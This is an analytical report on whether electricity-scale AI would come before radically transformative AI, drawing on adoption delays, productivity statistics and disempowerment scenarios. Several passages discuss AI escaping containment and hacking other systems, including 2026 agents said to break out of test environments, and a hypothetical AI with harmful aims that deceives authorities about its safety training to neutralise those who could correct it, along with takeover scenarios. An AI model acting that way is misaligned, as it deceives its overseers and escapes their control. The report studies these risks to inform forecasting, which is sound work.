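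RTAI would still not follow automatically, because a system that is excellent at AI research may be mediocre at everything else. Some participants at the CSET workshop thought it obvious that such a system would also succeed at most other tasks. Others thought a company would first have to collect data from each new field at great expense. AI companies have plenty of data on how AI research works, but much less on how hospitals or steel mills work.

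Toner and colleagues trace this disagreement to how much data a system needs to learn a new task and how far a field depends on trial and error, where each experiment must finish before anyone can design the next. If systems learn from little data and can practise in simulation, the effects of automated research could spread very quickly. If they can't, large changes outside AI companies will lag behind the automation of the companies themselves. During that lag, AI might well have effects as large as electricity's, and society would go through the precursor period after the decisive research had happened.

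AI may also become transformative before AI research is fully automated. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list large language models as possible TAI, and more companies adopt them every month. The longer full automation takes, the less likely RTAI is to arrive without an earlier period of TAI, so skipping that period is far more plausible if research is automated in 2027 than in 2040.

The lag would offer less protection if the systems escaped instead of being released. An AI that can run a research programme at an AI company is necessarily very good with computers, and it would not need data from steel mills to hack into other computers. The Indian Express notes that much weaker AI agents were already behind several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026.

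## How slow adoption could hide or lengthen the earlier period

A hospital that buys an AI system has to test it, train its staff, rewrite its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Delays like these could lengthen the precursor period, because firms might take decades to make full use of even the AI they already have. They could also hide the period, because if much better systems arrive while firms are still adapting to the old ones, the smaller change may have little effect on society before the larger one starts.

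### Why impact trails capability

Factories took about fifty years to make good use of the electric motor. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a central shaft that drove every machine. Owners who just replaced that engine with a large electric motor gained little. As Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* explains, the gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of along the shaft, but this meant redesigning the factory and all its equipment.

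Firms also had to change how people worked. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, draws on the economic historian Paul David's account of electrification. Workers in the new factories had more autonomy, so firms needed different hiring and training. Firms learned what worked only by experimenting, which helps explain why electricity's main boost to productivity came about 40 years after the first power stations.

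Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to face similar obstacles. Much of what employees know about their organisation isn't written down, so an AI system can't learn it from documents. Firms are also reluctant to share sensitive data with AI companies, and in fields such as healthcare the law may forbid it. Each industry, and sometimes each company, therefore has to do some of the learning itself.

Where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and lack of trust slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could partly rely on diagnoses doctors had made. Kapoor and Narayanan looked at about 50 ways institutions use predictions to make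 decisions about people, such as assessing criminal or insurance risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

People can also have access to AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. A 2025 guide in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reports that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The number of people who can use a new product on its release day is therefore a poor measure of its effect on society.

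### The productivity J-curve

While firms adapt to a new technology, their measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Firms pay people to redesign procedures, retrain staff and write software, and statisticians record most of the cost of this work but little of the value of the resulting procedures, skills and software.

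Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It buys an AI system and assigns four workers to spend four years reorganising the business. Each year of this work permanently raises everyone else's output by 2% of its original level. These numbers are invented.

| Year | Workers reorganising the firm | Gain from earlier reorganisation | Measured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | – | 100 |
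| 1 | 4 | 0% | 96 |
| 2 | 4 | 2% | 97.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 4% | 99.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 6% | 101.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 8% | 108 |

The firm looks worse off for three years, even though it is building something valuable. In the fifth year its output jumps by 6%, with the same AI system it bought at the start. For the same reason, weak growth across the economy may hide a lot of adoption, and a surge may be the delayed effect of a technology that is several years old.

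People can also use the curve to excuse poor results. A dip in productivity doesn't show that a boom is coming, because the first year would have looked the same if the four workers had wasted their time.

### Aschenbrenner's sonic boom

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used slow adoption to argue that change would come suddenly. He described the models of the time as "hobbled" because they had the raw ability to do a good deal of office work but lacked long-term memory, could hardly use a computer and couldn't stay with a problem for long. He compared them to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and has read none of the company's documents.

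He expected developers to fix this by about 2027 and produce a "drop-in remote worker". It would join a company like a new employee, read its messages and documents, attend calls and work alone on projects for weeks. Users of earlier models would have to do a lot of tedious work, changing their procedures and building new infrastructure. He thought it plausible that "the schlep will take longer than the unhobbling", meaning that firms would still be adapting to the older models when the drop-in worker arrived. The economic value of AI would then jump, in what he called a "sonic boom".

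Society might see little of the smaller change before the larger one arrives. If firms adopt a system at a steady pace over 20 years and something much better arrives after three, they will have gained 15% of its benefits by then, or 7.5% if adoption takes 40 years. Adoption usually starts slowly, so the real share would probably be lower.

A jump in output also requires enough chips to run the AI workers. Epoch AI's research page *Economic impact of AI* includes an estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents based on frontier models at once. The American labour force is about 170 million people, and agents can work around the clock. Companies will use many of those chips for other things, but a general hardware shortage may not prevent a jump.

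Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest for office work in lightly regulated firms, where the main obstacle to adoption is fitting the AI into the business. It is weaker where the law requires a licensed person to make the decision, because a better AI doesn't change the law. He accepted that society might slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but thought this would matter little once AI could automate AI research, so his case for such fields depends on an intelligence explosion.

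### Kapoor and Narayanan's decades

Kapoor and Narayanan think the same delays will keep AI's effects gradual for decades. They call AI a "normal" technology in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect its effects to be profound. In this report's terms, they expect a long precursor period.

They accept that AI methods may improve suddenly. But someone still has to turn a better method into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work before the products have much effect. They expect these steps to take decades, as they did for electricity and computers, partly because developers and users have to keep learning from each other. They also think that when AI takes over a task, the task becomes cheap and people move to work that AI can't yet do. There would then be no single moment when a large part of the economy became automated.

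Their best evidence comes from software engineering, where AI is most capable and there are few legal barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. They explain the gap by dividing the job into deciding what to build, building it, and checking and taking responsibility for the result. AI has taken over much of the building, which was never the main constraint on developers.

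This shows that a huge gain in one task can have a small effect on a whole job. It is weaker evidence about Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker, which would also do more of the deciding and checking. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that society can choose, through law and professional norms, to keep people accountable even if AI can work without them. But that makes their forecast partly a recommendation. A company that removes its human checks may also be able to undercut one that keeps them.

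AI's effects could also be slow now without being slow later. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's impact may well be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Aschenbrenner could fully agree, since the older models also spread slowly in his account.

### The assumption that divides them

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the dispute to a disagreement about where progress happens. In the AI 2027 scenario, a company develops superintelligence in a relatively isolated laboratory. Kapoor and Narayanan think progress comes from a feedback loop between research and real-world use, so it can't get far ahead of adoption.

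The disagreement is therefore over whether a laboratory can build a system that works well in an unfamiliar organisation without years of experience in similar ones. If it can, much of today's delay comes from defects in current AI and will shrink as developers fix them. If it can't, every new system will face the delay, however capable it is. Self-driving cars fit the second view, since developers needed two decades of gradually harder driving to make them work. But driving mistakes can kill people, so a self-driving car can make far fewer mistakes while it learns than a system that drafts invoices can.

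Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their 2025 guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without needing people. They thought researchers were nowhere near this. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic falls short of recursive self-improvement, but it makes their judgement harder to defend. Their main argument would still hold if research sped up, because they think the limits on deployment lie outside the AI and a better design can't remove them.

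### What the two camps agreed on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists points on which Kapoor, Narayanan and several AI 2027 co-authors agree. The list depends on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply.

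They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Industries will hand over tasks slowly as they come to trust the systems, and people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to move to other tasks. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that, in that case, their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

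Both camps expected AI to be at least as important as the internet. AI 2027 predicted that something far more important would follow very quickly, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected AI to develop much as earlier general purpose technologies did. So both expected some sort of precursor period but disagreed about how long it would last. The AI 2027 camp added in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if it took a long time to get from most jobs to nearly all of them.

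Some of the shared forecasts already look too cautious. The group thought that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, and that AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own. AI has since made major advances in mathematics and computer science, and AI 2027 has moved its own forecasts to much earlier dates. The forecast of gradual adoption has held up much better.

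### Has the precursor period begun?

In 2024 a group including Gruetzemacher suggested that generative AI might be the start of TAI. We can check this against Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition of TAI, which requires a practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life. We can also look for their key sign of such a change, a pervasive increase in productivity.

**Use and spending.** People use AI widely, but most don't yet seem to depend on it. In August 2026, one in five American workers told Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos that AI does work they used to give to a colleague or contractor (1,106 people surveyed, margin of error about 2.4 percentage points). In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated from a government survey that 11% of Americans, weighted by employment, were using AI at work, down one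 percentage point. The surveys used different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure growth.

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than these numbers might suggest, increasing several-fold in 2025 at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. These figures show that customers and investors value AI highly, but they are weaker evidence of how far AI has changed the businesses that pay for it.

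If AI were already having effects as large as electricity's, we might expect faster productivity growth across many industries. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) and *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), from the Polish financial daily Parkiet, report the official US productivity figures for businesses outside farming.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
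|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The headline productivity growth figure of 3.6% for the third quarter is an annualised rate, and quarterly rates vary a lot. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% before the pandemic, and it is now nearly 5% above its old trend. But the faster growth began almost three years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and growth has slowed since 2024 while AI has become far more capable.

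The gain isn't widespread either. Manufacturing productivity rose at an annualised rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter, and it fell among makers of nondurable goods. AI could still be contributing modestly to growth. Kapoor and Narayanan report that AI use in August 2024 implied a gain in labour productivity of between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, and normal year-to-year variation could hide any gain in that range.

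Ordinary growth today also rules out very little about the future. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, ranging from 0.1% to 30%.

Official GDP figures leave out part of the AI boom. According to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), the figures understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips in the United States while other firms manufacture them abroad, and the statistics miss most of the income from the design work. Epoch AI thinks the gap could reach 2 percentage points by 2028.

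Adding 0.3 points would raise productivity growth over the past year from 2.1% to roughly 2.4%, which is still below the uncorrected figure for 2024. More importantly, the missing money is what chip designers earn from the AI boom, not a gain that hospitals, shops or law firms get from using AI. If the gap grows to 2 points, America could have very fast growth that official figures largely miss, but that growth wouldn't by itself show that AI had changed most of the economy.

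A second problem is that spending figures alone do not measure how much AI work each dollar buys. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) describes a calculation by economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that spending on AI computing power is about $250 billion a year. As chips improve, the same spending buys more computing. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, so a fixed budget would buy 13 times as much of that performance after one year.

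Neither problem could easily hide a widespread gain in productivity. If AI let ordinary firms produce much more with the same staff, the extra output would appear in those firms' sales even if statisticians measured the AI industry badly. The J-curve better explains missing gains, since firms may still be reorganising in ways that will raise their productivity later.

The American labour market shows little sign of general upheaval. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in May 2026 that unemployment was below 5%. The Tribune reports that employers laid off or dismissed 1.6 million people in September, little changed from August, and had about 7.5 million vacancies. But this is only weak evidence against TAI, because electricity changed many jobs without leaving most people out of work.

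Companies' claims that AI caused their layoffs are unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the payments company Block, which cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and attributed the cuts to AI. But the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under severe financial pressure. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than a shortage of money. In another, 21% of executives had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% had done so because of AI they had already introduced.

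New York State asks companies to tick a box if AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. This count probably understates AI's effect on layoffs, because companies may have reasons to leave the box empty, but their public statements often exaggerate the effect.

AI's effects are more likely to show up first in hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who found that the number of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. A review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that employment has fallen among young workers in two occupations exposed to AI since ChatGPT's release, while it has held steady or grown among older workers in the same occupations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the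 labor market* calls such early findings weak signals. Pandemic over-hiring, tariffs and a reliance on immigrant workers could also explain why some occupations did worse than others.

**Capability.** The systems' abilities are far ahead of these figures. The freelance test that Christiano cited is one sign of this. In May 2026 Google said that a team of its agents had built an operating system for about $917. The company acknowledged that simple operating systems are a common student project and that public versions are easy to find. Kapoor and his colleagues criticised Google for not checking whether the agents had copied existing code, and for withholding the code and the logs. But they accepted that there was growing evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no human help.

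Whether TAI has arrived therefore depends on how we define it. Current AI very plausibly qualifies under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's final definition, which is based on potential. If TAI means a change that society has already gone through, it hasn't arrived. Many programmers would struggle to return to working without AI, but most hospitals, schools and shops could still give it up without rebuilding the way they operate, which they couldn't do with electricity. ChatGPT is only four years old, and electricity had also done little for factory productivity four years after Edison's first central power station opened.

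## Radical outcomes without an economic boom

If firms take decades to adopt AI, economic growth may stay ordinary for a long time, but that wouldn't guarantee an ordinary future. People could lose control over the future while output is still growing at its usual rate, or during a boom that looks like good news.

### The point of no return

Some years before he co-wrote AI 2027, Kokotajlo argued that forecasters pay too much attention to world output. He cares more about the point of no return, when it becomes too late to do much about the risk from AI. He thinks this point could easily come before growth accelerates noticeably (to something like 9% a year or more).

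AI can speed up growth only after developers have built systems with the right capabilities and people have put them to use. The point of no return also requires certain capabilities and some time for them to take effect. Kokotajlo's argument is that neither the capabilities nor the delays have to match. Suppose that developers build AI that could triple economic growth in 2030, but firms take ten years to adopt it. In 2034 they build AI that could take political control, and it does so within two years. The point of no return then comes in 2036 and the boom in 2040, although the economically useful AI came first. (These dates are invented.)

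Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the second delay could be shorter. To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design new products, build factories and compete with established firms. Conquest can be quicker, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. AI also has to be cheaper than workers to replace them across the economy, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could still be the power behind a political faction.

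At first, an AI with harmful aims might only need to neutralise the people who could correct it, not take over. It could do this, for example, by helping to convince the authorities that its safety training had worked, which many respected people would probably be saying already. Radical outcomes could also come about without a scheming AI. Rival superpowers might hoard their best systems, so that little of the value appeared in sales, or AI propaganda might leave the public unable to think clearly about the danger.

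A gradual rise in output wouldn't rule out a radical outcome before an economic boom. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government takes over the major computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output later doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, so the scenario meets Christiano's test even though people lost control before either doubling.

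This shows that the order isn't fixed, but not which order is more likely. Kokotajlo admits that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates, but he still thinks most of the risk from AI lies in worlds where the point of no return comes first.

When the two men discussed the argument, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. He thought AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier products, so firms could use them to speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions existed. But in November 2026 he warned that a takeover was possible within a year, and a takeover that soon would almost certainly come before any boom.

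### European empires and the growth figures

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They also dominated the oceans, with ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Their dominance was already hard for anyone else to reverse. Yet according to the estimates he used, world output was still roughly on its old trend and took off only around 1850.

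Christiano disagreed, saying that European growth was already "pretty crazy by 1700". He pointed to population estimates, taking those for individual countries from the Maddison Project, a collection of historical economic data. They imply these yearly growth rates:

| Period | United Kingdom | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
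| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14% was fast by earlier standards. If the population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to 1000 AD, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, but the usual rough estimates are closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo agreed that the leading countries are a better guide than the whole world, and he accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

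The Spanish column supports Kokotajlo's case, though. Spain conquered Mexico and Peru in the 16th century, yet its population growth barely changed between 1500 and 1700, so the growth figure would have given little sign of the conquests. Population is only a rough guide to output, but this is the kind of mismatch he had in mind.

He warns against relying heavily on the analogy, since other cases may fit AI as well or better. Colonial history has no obvious counterpart to an AI with aims its makers never intended. The people whom Europeans conquered could also see that they were being conquered without looking at growth figures.

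### One domain that changes everything

AI might also cause radical change through a single domain. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that autonomous weapons could lead to a great-power conflict, and that surveillance could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments. Neither outcome requires AI to have changed schools, shops or hospitals first. Narrowly transformative AI could therefore have radical results without a period of TAI in between or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

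Surveillance could have this effect because governments have always depended on people's cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even a dictator needs human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or side with protesters. AI that watched the population, predicted unrest and operated weapons would remove much of that dependence. The paper adds that a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to look after its citizens, much like governments that rely on oil revenue. The tax argument assumes that AI has already replaced a great deal of ordinary work, so it applies only well into TAI, but the argument about police and soldiers could apply much earlier.

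A small group could also gain lasting power without a coup. Qureshi presents the view of Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, that elections, laws and strikes could still exist but no longer restrain an elite with very capable AI. Her scenario involves vast AI workforces, so it too requires much more than cameras and facial recognition.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might lose control in the military through steps too subtle to detect until they had already given up their authority. The paper calls for a formal definition of this process, which would be needed before anyone could measure it. Output figures would be little help, because they might show higher defence spending before a war and would then fall once the destruction began.

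Whether these outcomes count as radical depends on the measures used. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone checked four for the industrial revolution. Lasting authoritarian rule would directly affect only one of them, the share of people living in a democracy, while a nuclear war could affect all four, mostly for the worse. But a worldwide regime that nobody could ever remove would matter enormously even if output and poverty stayed on trend, so a lack of change in the other measures is a poor reason to call it minor.

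### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario they call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without anyone seizing power. They give two reasons why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. The first is that people deliberately influence these systems by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second, which they think is easier to overlook, is that the systems can't function without human work and thought. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. Competition then pushes firms and governments to hand over more work to AI, because those that hold back fall behind.

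Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. People therefore do much of the work and choose much of what the economy produces. If AI replaced them as workers, they would lose their main source of income and, with it, much of their influence over what companies make. Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

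Using one system to correct another may only move the problem from one to the other. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, people might live well, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes or labour. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also use their money to influence the government and public opinion.

Economic figures might look excellent even as people lose economic influence. In the milder version, *relative* disempowerment, people stay rich but their share of economic influence shrinks. GDP grows quickly, but a growing share of it consists of things like computing infrastructure that AI systems use for purposes irrelevant to people. People struggle to afford basic resources only in the severe version, *absolute* disempowerment. Wages could be misleading too. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages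 rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

The process could begin before AI systems work independently. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less faithfully, they could win. Important work would then drift away from what people want.

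*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, so delegation alone doesn't meet this definition. The second condition is harder to check, because a society might not discover that it can't take back a decision it has delegated until it tries.

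### Small harms and a sudden collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or irreversible decline. A *decisive* risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent machine. An *accumulative* risk builds up from smaller harms that gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse.

Her example takes place in 2040 and involves no superintelligence. Fake media have made rational public debate difficult, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too divided to respond together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

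A simultaneous attack on three continents would be a disaster for any society, so we can't tell how much of the collapse comes from the earlier damage. Kasirzadeh's general argument is that a weakened society could collapse after a fairly modest shock, and a smaller trigger would have tested that argument better.

She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or permanently losing its potential. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a regional outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her point that trouble spreads quickly, but economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that a civilisational collapse would be permanent.

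In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticise a model of how humanity might survive AI. She suspects the model leaves out accumulative risks because of the way many people in AI safety picture an existential threat coming about. Forecasts of RTAI could have a similar gap if people look only for a dramatic new system.

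Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe gradual change, but their scenarios imply nearly opposite economic figures. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the economy is unstable for years and then crashes, while the economy Kulveit et al. describe could grow rapidly as people lose control of it.

### What the critics say

Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is the most detailed reply to Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that some will still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to capital owners, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. He therefore expects power to become extremely concentrated among a few people, unless AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims people did not intend. He thinks it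 is about ten times less likely that everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI than that either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI occurs.

Kulveit replied that owning something on paper doesn't guarantee control. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how much to collect or how to spend it. Kulveit expects government AI to serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge. A commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and Parliament's supporters overthrew James II. By that analogy, AI systems would have to take over some countries by force before others gave in, which looks much more like the usual AI takeover scenario.

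Davidson also asks why a few dozen leaders with truthful AI advisers wouldn't see the danger and coordinate. One of Kulveit's co-authors answers that they might see it and accept it anyway. A leader could choose a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting the AI do as it likes afterwards, and others would feel pressure to make the same bargain to keep up.

Davidson has the better argument about money, because the economic argument alone doesn't show that owners would have to give up their capital. But his alternative is still radical, because most of humanity would have lost its influence if a few hundred people controlled nearly everything and nobody else could change that.

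In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios for treating the public as too passive. He argues that their feedback loops only make things worse and leave out the organised resistance that has often met disruptive technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in America, Europe and China, which makes a uniform global outcome less likely.

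This is a fair criticism of how smoothly the scenarios unfold. Kasirzadeh includes riots, but mainly after the power has failed. Resistance might fail, however, and Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. His argument gives better grounds for expecting open conflict than for expecting people to keep control. He thinks that expecting very powerful AI could itself cause severe social disruption, so politics might change drastically before either the technology or economic output did.

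### When the larger change never comes

AI may also change life about as much as electricity did and then go no further. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's example of a change that did not widen is nuclear technology, which they class in their final version as only narrowly transformative. It therefore shows that a narrow change can fail to become broad, but not that a TAI-sized change can happen without a radical one following.

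The three technological waves they list after the industrial revolution are better examples. These waves brought steel, electricity and the combustion engine (1860–1900), synthetic materials and electronics (1930–1950), and computers and telecommunications (from 1980). None has so far led to another change on the scale of the industrial revolution. If AI resembles them, TAI could arrive and RTAI might never follow.

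It may be too early to count computers, the last of the three, because they made AI possible. If AI does become radically transformative, historians could reasonably say that computers led to it many decades later. Electricity would also deserve some of the credit.

AI might stop at the level of TAI because further improvements become too hard, or because governments restrict the most powerful systems. People living through such a period couldn't easily tell it from one that leads to RTAI. So even a sound argument that TAI will come before RTAI is not by itself a reason to expect RTAI.

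Stopping there wouldn't guarantee safety either. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone warn that severe cases of TAI could do permanent damage by making biotechnology or nuclear weapons more dangerous.

The table compares these cases with two familiar ones, Christiano's gradual takeoff and automated research inside a single company.

| Case | Is there a precursor period? | Does the change show in output? | Is the end radical? |
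|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI transforms the economy first | Yes | Yes, over several years | Yes |
| A company automates AI research in secret | Very short or none | Hardly, until the company releases the results or the systems escape | Yes, if the systems are also good at other work |
| The point of no return comes before growth accelerates | Possibly | Not in time | Yes |
| Military AI leads to a great-power war | Not necessarily | Little before the war, then a fall | Yes, if the damage is lasting and widespread |
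| Surveillance makes authoritarian rule permanent | Not necessarily | Perhaps not at all | Yes politically, but less clearly on other measures |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, probably a long one | Growth may be fast and hide the loss of influence | Yes |
| Small harms build up to a collapse | Probably | Instability, then a crash | Yes, if society can't recover |
| TAI never leads to RTAI | TAI arrives, but nothing larger follows | Probably, after a delay | No, unless TAI itself causes a lasting catastrophe |

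## Whether an earlier period would serve as a warning

People who ask whether TAI will come first often hope that it would serve as a warning. Several years of change on the scale of electricity might teach governments and researchers how AI goes wrong while they can still correct their mistakes. That depends on five conditions:

- People can see that the period has begun.
- Its problems resemble the later, more dangerous ones.
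- It lasts long enough for people to act.
- They do act.
- Governments and other institutions come out of it no weaker than they went in.

Anyone who relies on a warning needs all five conditions to hold. If, for example, each had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance of all five holding would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone can therefore be fairly optimistic about every condition and still doubt that the warning would work.

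A warning can also come without a precursor period. In 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other companies while American productivity and unemployment looked fairly ordinary.

### Choosing the signs in advance

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a method for deciding ahead of time which advances in AI to watch. The name comes from the birds that coal miners used to detect bad air. Whittlestone also helped to define TAI and RTAI, but in this paper "transformative AI" means any advance that could affect society in significant and hard-to-reverse ways. The method has three steps:

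1. Experts list milestones on the way to a particular event. Researchers ask them about things they know at first hand, such as what limits the methods they use every day, and turn each limitation into a milestone.
2. The experts connect the milestones in a causal graph. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes further progress on B possible.
3. They pick out the canaries, which are milestones with many outgoing arrows or bottlenecks on the way to something important.

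One of the paper's examples concerns AI that performs about as well as an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant work. For the first step, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts, including computer scientists and neuroscientists, about what kept machine learning from reaching that level. They then drew the arrows themselves, though in real use a group of experts would draw them. One chain goes from handling abstract concepts, to accounting for things that can't be observed, to reasoning about causes.

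The third step produced three canaries. The first is the ability to represent the features of an input separately and recombine them, which they thought would support grammar, mathematical reasoning and several other abilities. The second is flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise what it had learned. The third is the ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as other people's intentions.

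The first canary would have been hard to use because, although AI has since become extremely good at mathematics, it is difficult to say when it acquired the right kind of internal representation, or whether it ever did. Flexible memory is easier to check because users notice when it is missing. Patel, for example, complained that current models lack basic learning abilities. The method would probably work best with milestones that outsiders can test.

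Using "canaries", milestones that would warn of larger advances, also assumes that there would be time to act on the warning, which is the point in dispute. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that a warning sign is useful only if some time passes between one milestone and the next, and that some canaries could lead to very rapid progress. In a radical shift, the warning might come too late. Cremer and Whittlestone also worry that a good map of milestones could show researchers what to work on next and so speed up the developments it was meant to warn about.

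### Signs inside AI companies

If AI research accelerates first, the best signs of this will be inside a few companies. Toner and colleagues list 14 indicators from the CSET workshop and sort them into three groups.

| Kind of sign | Indicators | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Broad abilities | Doing tasks that take people a long time; doing messy tasks; learning new facts and skills on the fly | Hard to measure, and only indirectly about AI research |
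| Benchmarks of AI research | Engineering; running experiments; proposing ideas; setting strategy | Real work is messier than a test |
| Activity inside companies | Spending; hiring; size of the tasks given to AI; which tasks people still do; gap between internal and public models; pace of progress; researchers' impressions | Companies control the data, which may show a change only after it has happened |

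They considered three of these especially valuable and fairly easy to collect now: the length of tasks AI can do, the pace of progress in AI research, and the impressions of researchers at the companies.

The four benchmarks cover successive levels of work, from engineering up to strategy. Full automation requires AI to reach the top levels, but in January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no existing benchmarks for the top two, and AI may not make visible progress there until shortly before full automation. They therefore suggest measuring how quickly AI advances through the lower levels.

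Even good data may not settle the argument, because each side can dismiss evidence against its view as temporary. If an otherwise capable model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress will take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress will blame the software connecting the model to the computer.

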